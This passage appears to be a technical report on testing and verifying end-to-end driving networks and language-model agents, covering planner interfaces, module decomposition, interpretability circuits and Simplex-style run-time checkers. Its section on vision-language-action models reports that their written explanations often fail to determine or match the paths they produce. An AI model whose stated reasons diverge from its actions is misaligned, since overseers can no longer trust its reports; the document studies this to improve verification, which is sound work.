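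Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, argues in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) that the interface between perception and planning is ill-defined and loses information. He says that passing uncertainty through the whole system is very hard. Suppose a detector is 55% sure that a dark shape is a pedestrian, but the object list includes only detections above 60%. The planner receives an empty list and the car drives on, although the camera images contained a good reason to slow down. Engineers could add the probability to the list, along with the pedestrian's posture and direction of gaze, but every addition gives them more to specify and test.

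Elluswamy's second argument, in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), is that some decisions are hard to express as rules. For example, a car can avoid a puddle by moving into the oncoming lane, but whether it should depends on the puddle, the oncoming traffic and how far ahead the car can see. In another example, a car waits for chickens that are crossing the road but drives around geese that are standing still. Elluswamy doubts that anyone would want to build a chicken-leg detector to tell the two apart. He adds that a single network takes a predictable time to respond, which matters when a car has to act immediately.

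Errors can also accumulate across modules. If perception, prediction and planning are each correct 99% of the time, their errors are independent, and none can correct an earlier mistake, all three are correct at once about 97% of the time. Guan and colleagues add that each module may be optimized for a score that has little to do with good driving.

Elluswamy estimates that 30 seconds of input amounts to about two billion tokens (small pieces of data), which the network must reduce to two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration. He acknowledges that it can easily learn false correlations in doing so, and he considers evaluation the hardest problem. Tesla has a commercial reason to solve these problems with data, since it sells cars with cameras but no lidar and can collect examples from its customers' driving.

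Wayve, a London company, makes a similar case but designs its system to work with many kinds of sensors and chips. Its vice president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, says that programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations nobody foresaw. According to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), the company has raised $2.8 billion and hopes to license its software to almost any carmaker. A system that needs no detailed maps or local rules would be much easier to sell in new countries. Nissan, one of its customers, calls the technology the most advanced but finds it hard to see how it makes decisions.

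The two sides differ less than their slogans suggest. Tesla's network can also output objects, traffic signs and explanations in words, and Wayve's produces a map of safe paths. Mobileye's leaders would accept an extra subsystem that bypasses the sensing state. Engineers can therefore get some description of the scene from most of these systems. For verification, whether the planner depends on that description matters more than whether the description is available.

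### Stacks that engineers train together

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023) introduced UniAD, which made jointly trained stacks influential. One network tracks road users, maps the road, predicts how those road users will move and which areas they will occupy, and plans the car's path. Its designers organised these tasks to support planning.

The parts communicate through queries, which are lists of numbers that each represent, for example, one nearby vehicle. The network can decode a query into a box with a position, speed and type, which engineers can compare with the real vehicle. But the next part of the network receives the query itself, which may contain much more than the box shows.

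Later systems changed what passes between the parts. VAD represents roads and vehicles as simple geometric lines instead of dense grids, and SparseDrive uses a small number of queries to save computing time. According to *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025), PARA-Drive learns perception, prediction and planning side by side during training but runs only the planning part in the car. Its object outputs are therefore used only to help the network learn. Elluswamy likewise says that Tesla can detach some reasoning outputs after training.

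Even with fixed interfaces, the parts would not be fully independent, because good driving often needs information to flow in both directions, as Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues explain in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026). When a car merges, the other driver may slow down because the car moves over, but the car should move over only if the other driver will slow down. The prediction and the plan therefore depend on each other, and this circular reasoning can lead to bad driving even when every value passed between the prediction and planning modules is permissible.

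### If the object list is right, is the plan right?

In the braking car, the decision software received only the detector's report. Its plan was a function of the list of objects:

plan = *g*(list)

Engineers could therefore test the detector and *g* separately. In GM's design, the planner has a second input:

plan = *g*(list, embedding)

The embedding breaks the contract, because we can now infer much less about the plan from a correct list. The same list can accompany many different embeddings, and the planner may brake for one and accelerate for another. The embedding can recover information the list has lost, so the car may slow down for a pedestrian who is missing from the list. But it may equally cause the car to brake for a shop sign when the list is perfect.

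Engineers can test how much the planner uses an intermediate output by changing only that output. Guo, Chen and colleagues did this in *CADET* (2026), using SparseDrive on 81 moments of recorded driving. They erased 4,016 road users from the planner's input, one at a time, and measured how much the planned path changed. They also judged whether each road user could physically affect the car, based on its position, speed, type and detection confidence.

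Erasing a relevant road user changed the plan by 4.6% on average, compared with 0.5% for an irrelevant one. The planner therefore used its intermediate representation, and mostly sensibly. But in a typical frame, erasing the most influential irrelevant road user changed the plan by 4.8%, about as much as erasing an average relevant one.

This last comparison exaggerates the problem because it measures the largest of about 40 values in each frame against an average. Some of the influence may be reasonable, since a careful driver slows down beside a row of parked cars even if none of them is about to move. The method itself seems sound. The team tested it on a simulated planner that they had deliberately made to brake for mailboxes and billboards. The method found 89% of the real examples of this fault, and 95% of the objects it flagged were real examples.

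*CausalVAD* (2026) tried a cruder change, adding noise to the features that connect the planner to other road users or to the map. In a small version of VAD, the strongest noise raised the collision rate from 0.44% to 1.87% when added to the road-user features and to 2.37% when added to the map features, so these features affect the plan too.

Neither experiment shows that the displayed list determines the plan. Both changed the numbers inside the network, which carry more information than the boxes on the screen. A stricter test would change only what the boxes show, such as a pedestrian's distance, and check whether the plan changes as it should. Such a change would have no effect in PARA-Drive, because the boxes don't exist while the car is driving.

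### Do written reasons determine the path?

Some driving models, called vision-language-action models, take in images and text and write an explanation before they produce a path. NVIDIA's Alpamayo writes a sentence such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck", and a second component then calculates the car's acceleration and turning. If the path depended on the sentence, testers could check the reason and the movement separately, much like the outputs of two modules.

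Alpamayo's design doesn't guarantee this. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the second component has access to everything the language model has stored about the scene, including the images, the car's recent motion, and the sentence. It can therefore get all the information it needs without using the sentence.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, measured what four models actually do. They edited each model's own explanation, kept the images the same and let the model calculate a new path. To allow for changes caused merely by different wording, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning. They then compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras. In a separate test, they checked whether the original path ended on the side that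 the explanation named:

| Model | Effect of rewriting the decision | Effect of deleting the text | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 8% | 19% | 187 of 202 |
| ORION | −1% | 7% | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | 0% | 71 of 155 |

The percentages are shares of the change caused by blanking the cameras. For example, rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's decision moved its path by 0.64 m on average, while blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 m.

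AutoVLA's text described its path well, but changing the text's meaning affected the path less than deleting the text did. The text and path probably agreed mainly because both were based on the same images and driving instructions. Alpamayo-1.5's path depended more on the meaning of its text, yet the direction given in the text matched the path less than half the time. Agreement between a model's text and its actions is therefore poor evidence that the text caused the actions.

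The direction test may be somewhat unfair to Alpamayo. It uses the position at the end of the path, so a car that moves left within its lane on a right-hand bend could count as a contradiction. Still, Alpamayo-1.5's typical "left" and "right" paths ended only 1 cm apart, while AutoVLA's ended about 7 m apart.

A weak response to edited text isn't necessarily a fault either. If someone replaces "stop for the pedestrian" with "the path is clear", a safe model should rely on its cameras. But because the path may not follow the sentence, a tester can't approve the path by approving the sentence. When Manalu and colleagues edited images to remove the object that a model had given as its reason, the new explanation no longer mentioned the object, but the new path did not always match the new explanation.

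*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models on questions about cause and effect in traffic and on the accuracy of their paths. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% of the questions correctly, below the 45.8% expected from guessing, although its paths were among the more accurate. Across all the models, the correlation between the two scores was −0.1. This is weak evidence that the two abilities are unrelated, because with only 13 models the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.5.

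The team also gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory explanations in one scene, and the path didn't change. Manalu's team did find an effect in the same model, and that result deserves more weight because it comes from 349 recorded driving events.

Developers could try to strengthen the link through training. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a reward that combines the accuracy of the path with a score for faithful reasoning. This might make the explanations more reliable, but the planner could still bypass them. To prevent that, engineers would have to give the planner only the explanation, and a sentence conveys precise details, such as the exact position of a truck, poorly.

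### Layered tests around a language model

Software built on language models often has a clearer division between learned and programmed parts. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz give the example of asking ChatGPT to multiply 3,456 by 3,678. The language model writes a short program, a conventional computer system runs it, and the language model puts the answer in a sentence. Testers can check the system that runs the program without involving the language model.

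Suppose a shop uses a language model to handle refunds. The model can look up an order, search the shop's policies and send a refund request to a payment program. Many layered tests are still possible:

| Part | Possible test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | A known order number returns the correct record | Whether the model looks up the right order |
| Policy search | The search finds the right page for a set of sample questions | Whether the model applies the policy correctly |
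| Message format | The program rejects a request with no amount | Whether a valid amount is the right one |
| Control program | Scripted replies, including faulty ones, lead to the right next step | What the real model will reply |

The first three are unit tests, and the last is an integration test in which a script replaces the model. All four remain valid if the shop changes models, because none depends on the model's weights. The model's own decisions have no such test. Nobody can specify the right response to every complaint, and a new version may mishandle some that the old one handled well.

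This interface is also narrower than the one inside a jointly trained driving stack, because the payment program receives only an order number and an amount, not the model's embeddings. If the program refuses every refund above the purchase price, testers can verify that this limit holds whichever model sends the request, though they can't verify that the customer deserved the refund.

### A V-model for language-model agents

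Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, applied the V-model to agents, which are language models that repeatedly choose an action, read the result and decide what to do next. In the common ReAct design, the same model makes the plan, carries it out and judges whether the result is good enough. VReAct separates these jobs and gives each level of the task its own check:

| Level | Check |
|---|---|
| The user's request | Does the final answer meet it? |
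| The division into subtasks | Do the intermediate results fit together? |
| A single step | Did it return a usable result of the right type? |

Simple programmed checks, called gates, run first, without calling a language model. For example, a gate can reject an empty answer or a place name given in reply to a "who" question. A language model can then judge what rules can't decide. If a check keeps failing, the agent stops and reports which level failed.

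The pilot study used a small model with 8 billion parameters and five questions that each required four linked facts. It included the first and last checks in the table but not the middle one. Afoud and Wu ran most configurations twice on each question:

| Configuration | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Plain agent | 0 of 10 |
| Plain agent with a planner | 0 of 10 |
| Agent with gates | 8 of 10 |
| Agent with gates and a planner | 1 of 10 |
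| Agent with gates, a planner and model judges | 4 of 7 |

The improvement from 0 to 8 amounts to only four questions out of five, because the second run with gates repeated the first. The plain agents never finished a task. They searched until they reached a limit of 12 steps or, without that limit, until the provider cut them off.

The versions with gates also had loop controls, including one that stopped the agent from repeating the same action. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this control alone might explain much of the improvement, and they plan to test the gates and the loop controls separately. The gates clearly helped in some cases, since 8 of their 24 rejections led the agent to a different answer that passed the checks. The model judges produced one such correction from three rejections.

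One failed question shows what an integration check could add. The agent had to find the son of a navigator who explored the east coast of a certain continent. Its second step returned a person's name, which the third step treated as a region. The third step therefore found the wrong explorer, and the later steps built on that error. Every result was of the type its own step required, so all of them passed the unit checks. A simple integration check could have caught the mismatch between the person returned by the second step and the region needed by the third.

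Programming tasks are better suited to testing this idea because tests already exist at several levels. In an example from Afoud and Wu, an agent corrects how a program writes time zones, and the edited part passes its own tests. The full test suite then shows that three other parts can no longer read the dates. Engineers can detect this ordinary integration failure without knowing anything about the model that wrote the change.

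### What does the extra structure cost?

In the VReAct pilot, dividing the task into subtasks made the agent much worse. Of the 12 runs that carried out a plan, only one gave the right answer, compared with 12 of the 15 runs without a plan. The planned runs also took 43% more steps. Each subtask received only a few steps from the overall limit, and an early mistake spoiled everything after it. The integration check, which Afoud and Wu have not yet built, might have prevented some of this damage.

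These results come from a very small study of a weak model. In informal trials with larger models, plain agents did finish their tasks, and planning helped them. They also began to give confident wrong answers that the gates accepted but a model judge rejected. For today's much stronger agents, the programmed checks may therefore matter less for completing a task, and the quality of the judge may matter more. Using the same model as both agent and judge is a poor choice because the judge is likely to share the agent's mistakes.

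In driving, *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) suggests that detailed perception modules can also hurt performance. Its system, UAD, uses neither the usual perception modules nor hand-labelled objects. In an open-loop test, 0.43% of UAD's planned paths led to a collision within three seconds, compared with 0.71% for UniAD, and UAD ran 3.4 times as fast. But open-loop results are weak evidence about driving, and the two systems differ in more than their modules. UniAD's planner also receives queries instead of a readable object list, so the comparison doesn't show how much a strict interface would hurt performance.

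To measure how much a strict interface worsens driving, developers could train two systems on the same data, identical except that one planner receives only the object list and the other also receives the embeddings. If the first drove almost as well in closed-loop tests, the case for a strict interface would be strong. If it drove much worse, developers would have to decide how many extra crashes to accept for the ability to test the system in parts, and few developers would accept a large increase.

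## Can modules be found inside a trained network?

Developers who don't want to restrict a network with a strict interface could train it end to end and look for modules afterwards. If the modules had clear functions and worked independently, engineers could test each one as a unit. Software engineers have tried to cut trained networks into reusable pieces, and interpretability researchers have tried to work out how networks compute their answers.

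### One module per class

Pan and Rajan (2020), in *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, worked with classifiers, which are networks that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Their method turns a network that recognises the digits 0 to 9 into ten modules. Each module takes the same image as the original network and answers one yes-or-no question, such as "Is this a 5?" Making the module for 5 takes three steps:

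1. Run images of 5s through the network and remove the connections of neurons that do not respond. The remaining network would answer "yes" to almost anything.
2. Run images of other digits and restore the connections that matter most for rejecting them.
3. Merge the other nine outputs into a single output, "not 5".

All ten modules run in parallel to classify an image. If exactly one outputs "yes", its digit is the result. Otherwise, the result is the digit of the module with the highest confidence.

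Pan and Rajan tested this on 16 small networks for digits, letters, Japanese characters and clothes. The combined modules were on average only 0.01 percentage points less accurate than the original networks. But the modules were far from separate. The team measured their overlap with the Jaccard index:

overlap = (connections in both modules) / (connections in at least one of them)

If one module uses connections 1 to 4 and another uses 4 to 7, the overlap is 1/7, or 0.14. The average overlap in the 16 networks ranged from 0.40 to 0.75. A different version of step 2 reduced the average to below 0.1 in 13 of them, but the average accuracy fell to 23%.

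Two modules from the same network worked about as well together as a new network trained on just those two classes. Combining a digit module with a letter module lowered accuracy by 5.4 points on average. The modules for 3 and D were right only 54.8% of the time, about the same as guessing, while a new network scored 99.5%. The module for 3 had learned to tell 3s from other digits, not from letters. In contract terms, its guarantee holds only if the image shows a digit.

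Replacing modules also gave mixed results. When the team trained a network on too few 5s and replaced its module for 5 with one from a better network, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.7%. But in 40 more ordinary replacements, they report that only 10 improved accuracy and that it fell by 0.76 points on average. In one case, using a module for 3 from a more accurate network lowered total accuracy from 94.9% to 92.3%, just as the improved detector can make a jointly trained stack worse.

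*Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (Pan and Rajan, 2021) extended the method to convolutional networks, a standard type for images. These networks apply the same small groups of weights, called kernels, at every position in an image. Removing a weight would affect every position, so the method instead records which outputs to switch off. Accuracy fell by 1.8 points on average. Replacing modules within a dataset worked better than before, and 24 of 30 replacements matched or improved total accuracy.

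A Google photo app that had labelled a Black woman as a gorilla motivated this extension. Google suppressed the label, which hid the fault without repairing the model. Pan and Rajan built a classifier with 202 classes, including people and gorillas, and replaced its gorilla module. Accuracy rose from 26.0% to 27.2%, and they concluded that replacement can solve the problem. But accuracy over 202 classes doesn't show whether the classifier still mistakes people for gorillas, which a test of this repair would need to check.

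### Training a network to come apart

Ordinary training does nothing to keep the classes separate. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Modularizing while Training*, therefore added two goals from software design. Cohesion means that the contents of a module belong together, and coupling is the dependence between modules. During training, small extra networks select the kernels relevant to each image. Cohesion is high if images of the same class use the same kernels, and coupling is high if images of different classes do. Training then minimises

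classification error + α · (1 − cohesion) + β · coupling

where α and β set the importance of the two goals. After training, a kernel joins a class's module if it was relevant to more than 90% of that class's images.

The team compared this with CNNSplitter, a method that searches a finished network for relevant kernels. These are averages for two networks on two image datasets:

| | CNNSplitter | Modular training |
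|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before (ordinary training) | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy after | 89.8% | 91.5% |
| Share of kernels in each module | 56.8% | 14.6% |
| Overlap between modules | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Time to train and divide the network | 229 minutes | 108 minutes |

The two accuracy figures are not quite comparable, because CNNSplitter's is for reassembled modules and the other is for the complete network before it is split. In *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy dropped by over 40% when they assembled modules from modular training without further training. Qi's team avoided this in its reuse tests by adding a new output layer and training the assembled modules for a few more rounds, after which accuracy was only 0.8 points lower on average. The extra training is fine for reuse but a problem for verification, because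 it changes the weights, so earlier test results for the modules no longer apply.

Ngo and colleagues proposed MODA, a method that needs no extra networks or later training. It rewards the network for using the same neurons within a class, different neurons for different classes, and few neurons overall. In the best case, the modules averaged 2.1% of the original network's size. Replacing modules in weak networks with ones from stronger networks raised accuracy on the replaced class by 12 points and on the other classes by 3.5. The gain on the other classes means that a change to one module affects results for the others.

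### Does equal accuracy mean equal behaviour?

Most of this work judges a division by its test accuracy. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, object that two classifiers can have similar accuracy but disagree on difficult inputs, where a small change would alter the answer. They examined the 20% of inputs on which the original network was least certain. A division passed if the combined modules disagreed with the original on at most 10% of these inputs, no two modules overlapped by more than 0.5, and each module was at least 30% smaller than the original.

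One language network passed when it sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, with 5.2% disagreement between its modules and the original network and a maximum overlap of 0.36 between modules. The same type of network failed when it sorted news into four categories, with 21% disagreement. Another method had only 1% disagreement on the encyclopedia entries, but its modules were 99% identical. Both types of vision network failed in every configuration because their modules either disagreed with the original too often or overlapped almost completely.

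Lee and colleagues conclude that language networks can be divided and vision networks cannot. This is too general, because they tested only two language tasks and one of them failed. The failures in vision are still discouraging for driving. Lee and colleagues give a plausible explanation, that vision networks use many of the same features for different classes.

Even in the successful case, the module for one category disagreed with the original network on 51% of the difficult inputs. The other modules compensated for this when their answers were combined, but layered verification would reject such a module before anyone assembled the system.

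### Is a class module a unit?

A class module resembles a unit in some ways. Testers can run it alone, and because it is a separate copy, engineers can change its weights without changing those of the other modules. But its specification is no easier to write than the original network's. Nobody can list every image that shows a 5 or every image that shows a pedestrian.

The method also splits a network into one module per answer, whereas layered verification needs one module per stage. Applied to an end-to-end braking network, it would produce one module for "brake" and another for "don't brake". Each would take the raw camera image, find the obstacle, estimate its distance and make a decision, so engineers still couldn't test the decision by entering a distance and a speed.

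Some networks divide by function. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) describes networks that learned several arithmetic or logical rules at once. The part extracted for each rule worked better on that rule than on the others, although the parts shared some structure. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) describes a network built from fixed blocks of neurons and trained to use only one block per layer for each input. The boundaries are clear, but training determines what each block does, so engineers still have to find out what to test.

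### Circuits and how to test them

Researchers are more likely to find stages through mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations. They look for circuits, which are sets of neurons or other small parts, and the connections between them, that together carry out an identifiable task.

Suppose a researcher claims that twelve neurons in a braking network represent the distance to the nearest obstacle. One way to test this is ablation, or disabling parts of the network, for example by fixing their outputs at their average values. The twelve neurons are sufficient for the task if the network still judges distance correctly with everything else disabled, and necessary if it fails with only those twelve disabled.

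Patching is more specific. The researcher runs the network on an image with an obstacle 60 m away, but replaces the values of the twelve neurons with those from an image where the obstacle is 20 m away. If the claim is right, the network should brake.

Disabling almost any part of a network can do some damage, so researchers also need a control. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) examined attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, in models with about a billion parameters. It compared the effect of disabling the heads in a circuit with the effect of disabling randomly chosen heads in the same layers. In one model, the control result depended heavily on which heads were drawn. The paper recommends at least five random draws if the control has a large or unexpected effect.

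### Small circuits at a high price

Neurons in ordinary networks usually take part in many tasks, which makes circuits large and hard to understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent this by training language models in which most weights are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights, which left about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

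The models learned to continue Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the team removed as much of the model as possible while leaving it able to do the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Ablation confirmed that the circuits were sufficient and necessary for their tasks.

One task was to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has only nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. An engineer could write a specification for each step.

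Another circuit determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute this average, and the complete model did produce the wrong ending on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Engineers review code to find faults of this kind, which a test set of only short lists would miss.

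These circuits are not isolated, however. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine. Some of its neurons also respond to other things in ordinary code. Even so, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights in such models make sense individually, far more than in ordinary models.

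Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the best models, and have not found a way to keep them understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Explaining each circuit by hand took about a day. A car has to react within a fraction of a second, so a hundredfold increase in computing would probably rule out using sparse models there.

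The team also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between their internal values. When the researchers changed the sparse model's internal values for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second task. The method might eventually help explain models that people use, but the team calls the results preliminary.

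### From an explanation to a proof

Ablation tests a circuit only on sampled inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used an explanation of a network to prove how accurate the network is over all its inputs. Bound propagation, by contrast, usually covers small changes to particular inputs.

Their networks had one layer and the simple task of outputting the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can check them all. To find a shorter proof, the team worked out how the networks solve the task. The networks give larger numbers more attention, then copy the one that gets the most. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4. For the input 20, 20, 21, 20, the number 21 gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the attention.

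The order of the numbers hardly matters in this method. A proof can therefore check only sequences with at most three different numbers and derive a limit for the rest. Using more of the explanation shortens the proof further:

| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
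| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks in all three rows are 99.9% accurate. The shorter proofs guarantee less because the explanation is incomplete. The weights also contain small, noise-like irregularities, and a proof has to allow for the most harm these could do.

Suppose a network scores the right answer 0.25 above the next one, and errors in three parts of the network can each reduce this lead by up to 0.1. The errors will often partly cancel, but a proof has to allow for a total of 0.3, which is enough to change the answer. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of errors across components as a key obstacle. In a deep driving network, it could easily make the guarantee worthless.

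A better explanation leaves less unexplained, so the guarantee also measures the quality of the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method partly for this reason. The method still needs a precise statement of the right answer, which is easy to give when the task is to find the largest of four numbers but not when the input is a camera image.

### Does the structure survive retraining?

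Salay and colleagues argued that units inside an end-to-end network can change arbitrarily when engineers retrain it. This is hard to test because searching for a circuit can give different results even in an unchanged network. *CircuitSteer* (2026) repeated its search on Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, using different examples of the same behaviour. The sets of connections it found overlapped by only 0.58 for one behaviour and 0.77 for another, although using either set to change the model's behaviour had nearly the same effect.

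More careful searches can produce much more consistent circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a procedure that uses 1,000 random deletions to choose a circuit. Across 40 repetitions on image classifiers, the circuits had an average overlap of 0.97.

Another common tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that translates neuron activity into features that are easier to interpret. Its features can depend on the random numbers, or seed, used to start its training. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) found that 93% of features matched between seeds for a tiny autoencoder with 15 features, but cites a figure of about 30% for large ones. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), longer training reduces the number of unstable features but does not eliminate them.

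When researchers retrain the network itself, individual parts often change. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) found that 40–60% of the most important units differed between seeds. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compared language models in the same way and found that attention heads in the middle layers changed most, especially in deeper models. The combined signal that passes from layer to layer was much more stable. Weight decay, a common training technique, made the heads more stable.

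The overall method can stay the same even if the details change. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks with different seeds to find the largest number in a list, and the same explanation held for all of them. This is encouraging, but networks this small may have few other ways to do the task.

Salay's team was therefore right that engineers can't expect to find the same unit in the same place after retraining, but "arbitrarily" seems too strong. These experiments mostly changed only the random seed, though, and developers of driving systems usually retrain because they have new data, which could change the structure more.

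### When could engineers reuse a module's test results?

Suppose developers find neurons in an end-to-end braking network that seem to represent the distance to the nearest obstacle. Before relying on tests of these neurons, they would need a specification, such as "within 2 m of the true distance for every obstacle up to 50 m away". They could then compare the neurons' values with measured distances, as they would for a separate detector. The tests would have to include every type of obstacle, because the neurons might represent the distance to cars but not to pedestrians.

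The module would also have to be isolated, so that distance affects braking only through these neurons. Otherwise, developers could tell little about whether the car will brake from seeing that the neurons encode the correct distance. The same problem arises when a planner receives embeddings as well as an object list. Developers could patch in different distances and check that the braking changes accordingly. They would have to do this across the operational design domain, not just on the images they used to find the neurons. A second route for the same information might make the car safer, but testing only the first route would no longer be enough.

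Finally, the module would have to be stable. It could move to different neurons, as programmers can move a function to another file, provided that developers could reliably find it again and repeat its tests. The later layers would also have to use its values in the same way as before, or the old results for braking would no longer apply.

Developers could guarantee part of this stability by freezing the module and everything before it, as they could with the first piece of a network that CoVeNN has verified. But then the network could no longer adapt its perception to improve its driving, which is one of the main reasons to train it end to end.

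## Can a separate checker carry the safety argument?

Engineers can also leave the network as it is and put a run-time checker between it and the car's controls. This separate component accepts or overrides the network's proposed actions while the car is driving. If it blocked every dangerous action, the safety argument could rest on the checker alone, which may be small enough to specify and test like ordinary software.

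### The Simplex architecture

The classic design of this kind is called Simplex. It has three parts:

- The advanced controller performs well, but nobody has verified it. It could be an end-to-end model.
- The baseline controller is simple and possibly clumsy, but engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe. In the braking car, it might do nothing except brake as hard as possible.
- The decision module, which engineers also verify, chooses which of the two controllers is in charge.

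The decision module only has to determine whether the baseline controller could still keep the system safe after a command, not whether the command is correct. A state is recoverable if the baseline controller can keep the system safe from there. At every step, the decision module works out the worst state the system could reach before the next check. If that state is recoverable, the advanced controller may act. Otherwise the baseline controller takes over.

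Suppose the module checks ten times a second, the car travels at 20 m/s, and the model can accelerate by at most 3 m/s². In the 0.1 s before the next check, the car could cover 2.0 m and reach 20.3 m/s. Full braking at 8 m/s² would then take another 25.8 m (20.3² / 16). If the brakes respond at once, the model can keep control as long as any stationary obstacle ahead is at least 27.8 m away.

A car that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one. Either the model's next action leaves the car recoverable, or the baseline controller acts and keeps the car safe. The proof doesn't depend on the model's weights, so it holds for a network of any size and remains valid after retraining.

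Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the baseline controller in the original design keeps control permanently once it takes over. Their version returns control to the network when it is safe, and retrains the network after an unsafe command. They applied it to a ground rover crossing an obstacle field and an artificial pancreas controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes decision modules that calculate during operation which states the system could reach next.

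### A formula for a safe distance

The best-known rules of this kind for cars in traffic are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017. RSS formalizes five common-sense rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on the right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

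For the first rule, the safe distance between two cars driving in the same direction is

*d* = *v*ᵣ · ρ + ½ · *a* · ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a* · ρ)² / (2*b*) − *v*𝒻² / (2*B*)

or 0 if the result is negative. Here *v*ᵣ and *v*𝒻 are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate *B* while the rear car accelerates at its maximum rate *a* until it responds, and then brakes at no more than its guaranteed rate *b*.

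Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 5 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s². Then

*d* = 10 + 0.25 + 21² / 10 − 20² / 16 = 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.35 m

If the gap becomes smaller than this, the rear car has half a second to respond and must then brake at 5 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always follows this rule never hits the car in front, as long as the front car brakes no harder than *B* and doesn't reverse. In Simplex terms, the safe distance defines the recoverable states, and the required braking is the baseline controller. When several cars are nearby, the checker calculates an acceleration limit for each and applies the strictest.

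The rear car can't know how hard the car ahead is able to brake, so somebody has to choose *B*:

| Hardest braking assumed for the car ahead | Safe distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 21.0 m |
| 8 m/s² | 29.4 m |
| 10 m/s² | 34.4 m |
| No limit | 54.4 m |

A low value makes the proof apply to fewer real situations, while a very high value would disrupt traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values.

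RSS aims to ensure only that the car doesn't cause accidents. It can't ensure that the car is never in one, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't guarantee that none of them will hit it.

### What companies have built

Waymo uses a validation layer that checks every path its driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls the layer a "hard backstop" and describes it as "a separate, AI-based safety system" that uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This makes it different from the decision module in Simplex, which is a small programmed checker.

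The layer may also share some of the driving model's mistakes. Waymo wrote in its earlier description of its architecture that the World Decoder component produces both the car's paths and signals for validating them. Waymo doesn't report in either account what fraction of unsafe paths the layer misses. That fraction can't be worked out from Waymo's crash record either, because the record reflects the driving model and the layer together.

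NVIDIA combines a learned driving system with a conventional one. Marco Pavone, its lead researcher on autonomous vehicles, told NVIDIA's blog when the company introduced its Halos safety system that end-to-end systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification". A diagram from NVIDIA (2025) shows a modular stack producing a fallback plan alongside the end-to-end model's plan. In the diagram, safety guardrails and signals of anomalies or uncertainty inform the choice between the two. By September 2026, NVIDIA's Matt Cragun was describing an arbitration layer that evaluates the paths from both stacks in real time and selects one, according to Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026).

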